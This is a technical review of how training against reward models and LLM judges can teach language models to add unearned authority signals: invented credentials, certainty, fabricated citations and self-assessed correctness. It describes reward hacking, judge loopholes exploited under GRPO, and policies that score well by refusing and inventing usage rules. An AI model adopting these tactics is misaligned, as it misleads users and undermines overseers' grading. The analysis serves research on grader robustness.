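# Authority claims in language models trained against learned graders

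## What a learned grader is and what counts as an authority signal

Developers train language models in part by letting another model score their answers. The model being trained is the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A *learned grader* is any trained model whose scores select or reinforce answers. It usually cannot confirm a degree or open a cited article, but an answer may still contain *authority signals*, features that suggest a reader should trust it without showing that it is right. Evidence that training against learned graders makes policies produce more of these signals is strong for confident wording, suggestive for citations and thin for stated credentials.

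### What the text alone can settle

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. One answer reads, "Four days, if you cool it quickly." Another reads, "As a food microbiologist with fifteen years in the field, I can tell you with certainty that it keeps for four days if you cool it quickly. A 2019 university study confirmed this." The second answer gives the same advice but adds a profession, a tone of certainty and a reference that nobody has checked.

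*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) built its test material by having a language model add one or two invented citations and some academic jargon to wrong answers. The model was instructed to leave the factual claim unchanged. The same procedure made the correct answers casual and hedged, so a grader that chose the wrong answer may have been reacting to either change.

The difference between the two rice answers is evidence about rice only if the profession is real and the study exists, and a grader that sees only the answers cannot confirm either. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tie this limit to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory by which processing cannot recover a distinction that the input does not contain. A grader can also use its general knowledge, but they found that knowledge partial and unreliable. In one of their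 cases, a system retrieved three passages about building costs but answered that the cost of adding a second floor could not be determined. A grader that saw only this answer found no error in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the answer because one of them gave a price range.

The same pattern held across a benchmark for checking text against its sources. Three graders reached a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but its extra capability did not make up for the missing source.

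### Reward models

A *reward model* is a model trained on preference comparisons to give an answer a single numerical score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a layer that produces one number. Annotators, who may be people or other AI models, see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects those picks to scores. It takes the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to depend only on how far its score exceeds the other's:

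$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer, *y_l* the other answer and *r* the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

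Each comparison contains little information, as shown by a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human preferences that the survey uses as its running example. Asked who the South African president is, one answer said "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised the user to verify this with recent sources. It was more up to date, longer and more hedged, but the label records only that it won. Fitting the grader to thousands of such pairs estimates which features go with winning. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers. A certain tone gets a positive weight if annotators tended to prefer it after accounting for the other features. The procedure does not distinguish annotators who checked the facts from those who did not.

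Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list authoritative tone among the easily learned features that drew human approval and that training then exploits. This is a diagnosis they did not test by measurement. Collecting more comparisons helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that when data is the limiting factor, the real improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

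### LLM judges

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers, with or without written reasoning. A typical prompt, reproduced in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks for an analysis followed by a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other prompts show two answers and ask which is better. Rubric-based judges grade each criterion separately. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a model writes a list of criteria, a judge decides yes or no on each, and the score is the weighted average. If a criterion with two fifths of the weight requires the answer to support its claims with sources, a reference that the judge accepts adds 0.4 to the score. The judge may well accept an invented reference, because judges often work by reading alone and so struggle to verify even mechanical requirements that the rubric states correctly, as *Rubrics from the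 Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) observes.

The reward used in training can be more fine-grained than the grade a person would see. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges grade from 0 to 9 and used the expected grade as the reward. If a judge puts 60% probability on a 6 and 40% on a 7, the reward is 6.4. An authority signal can therefore change the reward without changing the most likely grade.

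In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) define a judge's *bias* as a systematic tendency to depart from an objective standard in its assessments. They test for a bias by rewriting the worse answer of a pair to include the suspect feature, keeping its original outcome as far as possible, and checking whether the judge's error rate rises. On a benchmark they built with this method, four of five strong models did no better than guessing. For judges that mark answers right or wrong, the corresponding measure is the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers accepted as correct.

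Some judges also have a reference answer and compare the answer they are grading with it. In the rice case, a judge whose reference gave the storage time would not need to rely on the profession or the study. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that a good reference makes judges less inclined to favor length and irrelevant detail. How much a reference helps depends on the reference and the task. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that on a deliberately difficult test set, GPT-4o judged 86.8% of cases correctly with references it had written itself and 88.4% after people had corrected them.

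Kumar and colleagues found that references helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, giving the judge only a correct reference summary was no better than giving it nothing extra, and adding the reference to the original article removed 82% of the precision gained from showing the article. The protocol requires the judge to mark by the reference it is given, but what the judge already knows can interfere with this. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies the resulting failures.

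### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. *GRPO*, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the spread of the scores. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If both rice answers are in the same group, any bonus for the credential determines which one scores higher, and over repeated training even a small bonus can teach the policy to claim credentials regularly.

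Developers often add a *KL penalty* during training to keep the policy close to the model it started from. The policy then maximises the score minus beta times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A large beta keeps the policy near that model. Liu, Yu and colleagues set beta to zero because the penalty did not improve their results.

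*Best-of-N selection* samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one the grader scores highest. The grader's preferences therefore affect the output directly, without changing the policy.

*Reward hacking* means scoring higher on the measure used in training while doing no better, or doing worse, on what that measure is meant to track. Some researchers use a narrower definition. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, describe overoptimization as the regime in which a rising training score strictly lowers the true one. The wider definition suits authority signals better, since claiming an invented profession can raise the score without making the advice about rice any better or worse.

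Detecting this requires a *gold check*, a more trusted test of quality that stays hidden from the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the method practical by replacing human labels, which were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, with labels from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against one of the smaller models and used the large model to score the policy independently. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. Adding a KL penalty affected this score in the same way as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

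A gold check of this kind is still a model reading text. Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model than their trained judges, as the gold judge. Some policies got high scores from it by refusing the request, making up a usage rule that the request supposedly broke, and declaring the refusal appropriate.

### Four kinds of authority signal

| Kind | What it is | Example | What would warrant it |
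|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described expertise | A statement that the answer's author has a credential, role or experience | "As a food microbiologist with fifteen years in the field" | The author has that background |
| Confident framing | Wording or a stated confidence level that presents the answer as certain | "I can tell you with certainty" | Answers given with that confidence are right about that often |
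| Claimed sourcing | References, quotations or mentions of studies offered as support, whether or not they exist | "A 2019 university study confirmed this" | The study exists and supports the claim |
| Self-assessment | A statement inside the answer that it is correct, complete, verified or in line with the rules | "I have checked this against current guidance" | The check took place and had that result |

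Self-described expertise is an unusual authority signal because a language model has no real career to describe. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) covers sixteen models and 19,200 responses. When asked how they had acquired their knowledge, some models described medical school and surgical residencies. The prompts had assigned them human professional experience, so the study shows that models will make such claims when given a professional persona, but not whether a grader's rewards produce them.

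Whether a claim is true and whether its cited source exists are separate questions. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Seven models hallucinated more when a citation was present, real or not, and the effect was largest when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. The models were responding to claims, not grading answers, but the design shows that a correct answer can still contain a false authority signal.

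### Signals from outside the answer

The policy writes all four kinds itself, whereas provenance information is a label attached to an answer, naming its author, institution or model. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added such labels to unchanged answers and found that judges favoured experts over other humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown authors. The judges' written reasons almost never mentioned the label. A policy cannot learn to exploit a label it cannot write, so this bias distorts evaluation but does not necessarily shape the policy. If the policy can imitate the label inside its answer, however, training can reward it for claiming expertise.

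Third-party endorsements also come from outside the model. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added one line to multiple-choice questions, saying that a person of a given rank thought a particular answer was correct. Here, too, the models were answering questions, not grading. If a policy itself writes that leading physicians agree with it, that counts as claimed sourcing.

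A policy that gives way to a user who claims to be a doctor is deferring to authority, which is a form of sycophancy. This differs from the rice example, where the policy itself asserts authority. Some of the same terms describe both behaviors. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sorts the ways users state opinions into 21 types, including expertise, outside sources and confidence.

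Evidence on users' claims of authority is divided. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated level of expertise had no effect on the models it tested. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) responds that those levels described skill but not institutional standing, and that models may discount first-person claims because any user can make them. Any policy can make them too, but whether graders also discount them is a separate empirical question.

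### Warranted and unwarranted signals

Authority signals can be informative. A real source lets a reader check the claim, and justified confidence helps a reader decide which answers need a second look. In an experiment by Mammen and colleagues, a board-certified physician's endorsement of the right answer raised one model's accuracy on medical questions by 38 percentage points, from a baseline of 54%, and endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it by 36 points. The researchers paired every rank with both right and wrong endorsements, so rank carried no information about which answer was right. Outside the experiment, physicians know more medicine than first-year students, and a model that trusts them more is not simply making a mistake.

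It is hard to say when that trust is deserved. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news wording that triggers cognitive biases, treats authority as a fault when it "substitutes for, rather than accompanies, evidential support". In its bad example, a leading nutrition expert warns of devastating chemical changes. In the good one, the same expert reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes among 4,200 people, from a named study. The rule is sensible for an editor who can look up the study, but a grader that only reads the text can't check it, so a policy that invents a sample size would pass.

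*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes up a philosophical account on which one party is an epistemic authority for another only if the second *correctly* believes that the first has superior knowledge of the subject. An authority signal is warranted, then, when what it conveys is true and gives a real reason to expect the answer to be right. A grader that ignored every authority signal would discard information. But if it adds the same bonus for an invented reference as for a real one, the policy can earn that bonus without doing any research.

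## How a small scoring bonus becomes a trained habit

Even if a grader scores an answer only slightly higher for including an invented reference, training can lead the policy to invent references in most of its answers. The mathematics behind this is well established. The experiments that test it measured agreement with users' false beliefs and empty answers to mathematics problems, so applying their results to stated credentials is an inference.

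### How a grader acquires the bonus

Suppose annotators compare many pairs of equally good answers, and in each pair only one answer carries an authority signal. Annotators who were indifferent to the signal would pick that answer half the time. Suppose they pick it 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a score difference into a win rate, so the difference that reproduces their choices is

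$$b = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

A reward model fitted to these comparisons will add about 0.4 points to any answer with the signal. The 60% is illustrative, and real preferences vary by signal and grader. An LLM judge has no such fitted weight, but the average change in its grade when an answer gains the signal plays the same role.

Only comparisons between an answer with the signal and an answer without it affect this weight. As Liu, Shi and Sun set out, the fit uses the differences between two answers' features, so a feature that both answers share cancels out. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the term "mixed pairs" for comparisons where only one answer has the feature. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but much of their mathematics holds for any feature an answer either has or lacks. They prove that, if the Bradley-Terry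 formula can represent the annotators' preferences, the feature earns a higher average score exactly when the log-odds that the answer with the feature wins, averaged over mixed pairs, are positive.

Averaging log-odds, unlike counting wins, lets a few decisive rejections outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose annotators choose the answer with a reference 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where they recognise the reference as invented. The average is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so references lose points on average even though annotators lean towards them in most pairs. This gives less protection against rewarding references than the average suggests, because a reward model that can tell the obvious fakes apart may learn to penalise only those.

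Hiring more annotators does not remove a preference they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that errors scattered around a stable judgment average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if every annotator judges independently. They study the strain of annotation work and offer its effect on preferences as a hypothesis to test. The statistical point also applies to annotators who all lack the time to open a reference.

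### How the KL penalty sets the size of the effect

Whether 0.4 points is a lot depends on beta, the weight on the KL penalty. The standard derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives in a few lines, takes one prompt at a time. Write π₀(y) for the starting policy's probability of answer *y*, π(y) for the trained policy's probability and *r(y)* for the score. Training looks for the π that maximises

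$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

while the probabilities sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ handles that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the starting policy with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by beta.

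Now let the score be *q(y)* + *b* for answers with the signal and *q(y)* for answers without it, where *q* covers everything else the grader responds to. If *q* has the same distribution in both groups, its contribution cancels when one group's total probability is divided by the other's. With *p₀* as the share of answers that carried the signal at the start and *p\** as the share after training,

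$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The bonus multiplies the odds of the signal by a factor that grows exponentially as beta shrinks.

A signal that appears in 2% of the starting policy's answers has odds of 1 to 49. With a beta of 0.1, a bonus of 0.405 multiplies those odds by about 58, and the signal ends up in about 54% of answers. With the same 60:40 annotator preference but a beta of 0.5, the multiplier is 2.25, and the share rises only to about 4.4%.

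The share stops at 54% because the penalty grows faster than the reward beyond that point. Moving from 2% to 54% raises the average score by 0.211 points and the penalty by 0.143, a net gain of 0.068. Moving from 2% to 100% would raise the score by 0.397 and the penalty by 0.391, a net gain of only 0.006.

A bonus is small or large only relative to beta. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing beta by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. A developer who tests a reward model only on how often it picks the better answer will miss this difference.

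Some developers also reset the penalty during training by replacing the starting model with the current policy as the point of comparison. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows algebraically that *k* rounds lead to the optimum for a beta *k* times smaller. Five rounds at a beta of 0.5 multiply the odds by 2.25 five times, so the signal again reaches 54%. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower beta gave equivalent reward model scores, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward. The formula for the optimum does not explain that gap, which seems to depend on the path training takes.

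### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation assumes that, apart from the bonus, answers with the signal score the same as answers without it. If they score 0.3 points lower for other reasons, their net advantage is only 0.105, and at a beta of 0.1 their share rises from 2% to about 5.5%. Signals also tend to occur together, so a bonus for one can make another more common.

Training can make a feature more common even when the feature lowers the average score. Shapira and colleagues derive that this happens exactly when the average of *e* to the power *r*/β is higher among answers with the feature than among answers without it. When β is small, the highest scores dominate that average. Suppose every answer without a signal scores 0. Of the answers with it, 99% score −0.1 and 1% score +1. The signal lowers the average score, so an auditor who compared only average scores would predict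 a decline. Training does make the signal slightly rarer at a β of 1, but at a β of 0.1 the rare high scorers multiply its odds by about 220.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction experimentally for agreement with false beliefs. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Endorsement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more endorsement on those prompts and less on the rest, so the measured score gap predicted the direction of change. A similar test for authority signals would compare the scores of answers with and without the signal and then increase N.

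GRPO follows a different rule, which *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) traces to two features of the algorithm. First, dividing by the spread of scores in the group cancels the effect of the bonus's size, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one if nothing else separates the answers. Second, the usual way of computing the penalty behaves like the KL divergence taken in the reverse direction at the point where training settles. The spread also shrinks as the policy settles on one kind of answer, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

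Their formulas for a question with two possible answers give the shares below, from a starting share of 2%. The GRPO columns apply when the answer with the signal always scores higher. The standard column uses the 0.405 bonus.

| Beta | Standard KL-penalised optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 99.8% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% | 96% |
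| 0.5 | 4.4% | 52% | 81% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 14% | 52% |

These GRPO figures are an extreme case, because real answers differ in many ways and those differences widen the spread of scores. If random variation means the answer with the signal scores higher in only 60% of pairs, the formula for groups of two gives 52% at a beta of 0.1 and 3.3% at 0.5, close to the results from the standard rule.

Developers often leave the penalty out, as Liu, Yu and colleagues did. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a training library, lists a default beta of zero and describes omitting the penalty as common practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when beta is close to zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting policy could already produce. The amount of training then limits the effect more than any penalty does.

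Best-of-N selection is more limited because it can only choose among answers the policy has already written. If 2% of answers carry the signal, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. Even a grader that always picked an answer with the signal could not select one more often than that. With a bonus of 0.405, the signal would appear in only about 4% of the selected answers, assuming their other qualities spread the scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point.

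### How the policy finds a rewarded pattern

In Vojnovic and Yun's formula for very large groups, any signal with a starting probability above zero ends up in at least 99% of answers at a beta of 0.1. Actual training samples a limited number of answers, so the policy may never write an answer containing a very rare signal, in which case the signal can't be rewarded.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that repeated GRPO updates with a pass-or-fail reward bring the policy's success rate to a fixed point above its starting value. Success in that proof means earning the reward, so any wrong answers that a judge passes also count as successes. The proof does not show which kind of wrong answer will become more common.

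Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, set out to predict this before training. They measured two quantities for each suspect pattern. Its *propensity* is how often the starting policy produces it, and its false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it as correct. Multiplied together, they give the pattern's *exposure*, the rate at which it earns undeserved rewards when training begins:

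$$\text{exposure} = \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

The policy was a model with 1.5 billion parameters that answered mathematics problems with whole-number solutions. The judges compared its answers with the correct ones, and their verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker was the gold check. The researchers tracked 14 families of patterns from earlier work, including meaningless symbols, fake system messages, and bare verdicts. Two of the families resemble authority signals. One consists of appeals to a superior analysis in support of the answer. The other consists of claims that the answer is correct, which refer to a proof without giving it.

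On its own, the policy produced patterns from the 14 families in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so even a judge that accepted every such answer would have given fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step on average. In three control runs without planted patterns, no pattern became common within 300 steps.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with each family of patterns replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every family received every dose. This separated how often the policy wrote a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it. They recorded the exposures, then trained with GRPO and no KL penalty.

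Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one.

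Later runs planted only two patterns at a time, and one pair consisted of the two that resemble authority signals. The policy produced the appeal to superior analysis in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time:

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \text{ undeserved rewards per step}$$

The allusion to a missing proof had a higher false-positive rate, 90%, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of answers, which gives about 1.4 per step. The policy exploited the appeal to analysis first, from step 60. An audit of the judge alone would have pointed to the allusion to a missing proof instead, because its false-positive rate was higher.

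Exposure predicts which pattern takes off first, but another may replace it later. When the researchers repeated this run with a different seed, the appeal to analysis took off at step 50, but the allusion to a proof followed at step 70 and had replaced it by step 300. Once most answers in a group use the same pattern, the group's average score approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then score above average.

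In the main runs, a pattern with twice the exposure also took off in about half as many steps. Each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers by the time it took off.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

GRPO gives more weight to a reward that few other answers in the group receive. Let *a* be the share of a group of eight that the judge accepts. Each accepted answer then gets a normalised score, called its *advantage*, of

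$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-a)}{8a}}$$

If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.54.

Lyu and colleagues built one set of problems that the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and another that it had solved five to seven times. In seven of twelve matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set, and it never did so on the easier set. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns in both sets, but an accepted pattern on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easier problem. The two sets also drew on different sources of problems, and the researchers note that they did not rule this out as a factor.

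To become a habit, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the policy's ordinary answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A pattern that passes 61% of the time is therefore a large improvement on hard problems but no improvement on easy ones. Adding this comparison to the exposure score improved its predictions, mainly because the revised score no longer flagged patterns on easy problems that never became common.

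This suggests that an empty claim of expertise would spread most easily on questions the policy usually gets wrong, but the study did not test that. It used one small policy, and the researchers seeded the patterns themselves. Seeded examples were about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main seeded runs and 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. The patterns also replaced the answer, whereas an invented profession usually accompanies one. For a credential, the relevant measure would be how much more often a grader accepts a wrong answer when the credential is attached.

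With that adjustment, exposure could still explain why some authority signals might spread sooner than others. Most policies already write confidently, so a grader that favours confidence can reward it from the first step. A policy that almost never describes itself as a microbiologist gives the grader few chances to reward the claim, however large the bonus. Prompts that assign a profession, or fine-tuning text written by professionals in the first person, could make such claims more common. In the mathematics runs with the four main judges, none of the 112 pattern-and-run combinations seeded at 0.3% took off, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4%.

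### Why the grader keeps rewarding an empty claim

Economists have studied when a claim deserves belief. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, but they can see a qualification. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one 1, and the qualification teaches nothing useful. Getting it takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for the productive worker and 1.5 for the unproductive one. If employers pay 2 to those who have it and 1 to the rest, the productive worker gains 0.25 by getting it and the unproductive one would lose 0.5. Because of this difference in effort, only productive workers get the qualification, so employers can rely on it.

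A language model can write "as a food microbiologist" as easily before a wrong storage time as before a right one. The KL penalty does apply to the phrase, but it penalizes text for being unlikely under the starting policy, whether or not the text is true. It therefore penalizes a false claim in common wording less than a true one in unusual wording.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model covers *cheap talk*, the economists' term for messages that affect the outcome only through the receiver's response. An informed sender sends a message, and a receiver acts on it. The message can carry information if the two want similar outcomes, but it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge, and beyond a certain point the receiver does best to ignore it. A policy trained only to raise its score is far beyond that point, because a favourable judgment raises the score whether or not the answer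 is right.

A policy that is right half the time might at first cite a study in 2.4% of its right answers and 1.6% of its wrong ones. An answer with a citation then has a 60% chance of being right, so a bonus for citations has some basis. Training against the grader then puts a citation in every answer. If the policy is still right half the time, an answer with a citation now has only a 50% chance of being right, so the citation no longer helps a reader judge the answer. The receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model would adjust by no longer treating citations as evidence.

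A frozen grader, which developers do not update while the policy trains, keeps adding 0.405 points to every answer with a citation. The average score has risen by almost that much since the start, which looks like progress on a training chart. Under GRPO, once every answer in a group has a citation, the bonus no longer affects their relative scores, so it stops changing the policy. But an answer that omits the citation now scores below its group, and training makes that omission less likely.

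Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy does not automatically correct the grader. If both answers in every pair cite a study, the citations cancel out when the grader is fitted, so the new data contain no evidence about how much weight a citation should get. To lower that weight, a developer needs pairs in which only one answer cites a study, and annotators who check whether the study exists.

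## How graders score credentials, endorsements and references in a fixed answer

Researchers can test whether an authority signal changes a grader's verdict by adding the signal to a finished answer, without training a policy. Many LLM judges react to authority signals in such tests, but not always favourably. A label naming an expert as the author tends to help an answer. Adding references cut one model's score roughly in half, but in another test judges often chose wrong answers with invented citations over correct answers without them. There is almost no direct evidence on how graders treat credentials that an answer claims for itself, such as "as a physician".

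### What has to stay fixed

In the rice example, a tester would keep the advice about four days and add only "A 2019 university study confirmed this." If a judge then picks this answer over a rival more often than it picked the original, the added sentence caused the increase.

Adding a credential, endorsement or reference also makes the answer longer, and length alone can affect a judge's verdict. When Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, lengthened answers without improving them, some judges shifted toward the longer versions and others shifted away from them. A second copy of the answer, with a neutral sentence of the same length added, would control for this. References can also add formatting, such as brackets and links, which needs a separate control.

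A reference is harder to add without changing what the answer claims. In one test item from *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, the rewritten wrong answer says a 2021 paper showed that charging a phone beyond 100% kills it. This adds a claim about a paper to the original claim about phones. Another item asks what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The answer marked correct says, with some doubt, that vaccination and autism are not linked. The answer marked wrong says that Wakefield documented a link in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. That paper was fraudulent and the journal retracted it, but it did claim a link. A judge might therefore pick the answer marked wrong because it responds more directly to the question, rather than because it mentions a journal.

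Judges also give different verdicts when the same comparison is repeated, so a tester needs to know how often this happens. The gap in quality between the two answers matters too, because a small bonus can only change the verdict when the answers are close in quality.

Studies use the term "authority bias" for several different manipulations, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), for example, applies it to both academic citations and expert endorsements. In some experiments, the model answers a question after reading someone else's opinion instead of grading an answer. Only the grading experiments are direct evidence of what training would reward.

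### Invented citations in the first tests

The early evidence comes from two papers published in 2024. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, tested judges with fake references. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, these references could make the judges' verdicts less accurate.

Ye and colleagues then built an automated test for twelve biases, including authority. They took pairs of answers from public preference datasets, and GPT-4-Turbo invented a supporting source for one answer in the pair. The source was a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person. Six judges compared each pair before and after the change. Writing *y* for the first verdict, *ŷ* for the verdict after the change and *y′* for the verdict on an unchanged repeat, the researchers calculated two rates over all *n* pairs:

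$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i=\hat y_i], \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i=y'_i]$$

A judge unaffected by the invented source would have about the same score on both. The gap between the two scores estimates how many verdicts the source changed beyond the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

| Judge | Same verdict on an unchanged repeat | Same verdict after the source was added | Gap in points |
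|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The authority test used 150 pairs, so sampling error alone could account for about six points. The results therefore show a clear effect for ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2, a probable one for GLM-4, and little evidence of any for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo changed about 15% of its verdicts when invented sources were added (a robustness of 84.6%), but it changed almost as many when nothing was added, so the robustness score alone would overstate the sources' effect.

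Web addresses affected every judge less than books or quotations did. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and familiar. If the changed verdicts favoured the answer with the source, a policy trained against these judges could gain more reward by inventing a book than by inventing a link.

The robustness rate doesn't show whether judges prefer answers with citations, because it counts changes of verdict against the cited source the same as changes in its favour. The paper's case studies do suggest a preference, since judges openly favoured answers in their written reasons for having citations, including fake ones.

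### When references lower the score

A second 2024 experiment found a large effect in the opposite direction. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding references to a model's answers was enough to raise its benchmark score. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. GPT-4o-mini judged answers from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B.

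For their first method, the researchers sorted the benchmark's questions into 11 broad subjects, such as web development and cybersecurity, and collected real references for each. They then appended the subject's list to every answer in that subject, whether or not it was relevant. For the second, more careful method, they chose five to seven references to suit each of GPT-4's answers to the same questions, then spread them through the corresponding Llama answer in a formal citation style.

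The first method reduced the score by 49% and the second by 48%. In many cases the judge's output described the citations as "unnecessary" and gave them as the reason for a lower mark. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges are robust to these common tricks. A cheat would have gained nothing from them, but the references still affected the judge's scores, which fell by about half. Ye and colleagues' measure would have counted every changed verdict as a failure of robustness.

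Feuer and colleagues also used the same judge to score answers from a different model, after changing one important fact in each answer to make it wrong. This reduced the score by only 13%, while a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. The two sets of answers are not strictly comparable, but the judge seems to have penalised unwanted references more than a serious factual error. All of these losses are shares of the original score. A model that fell from winning 10% of its comparisons to winning 5% would show a 50% loss, so few verdicts may have changed.

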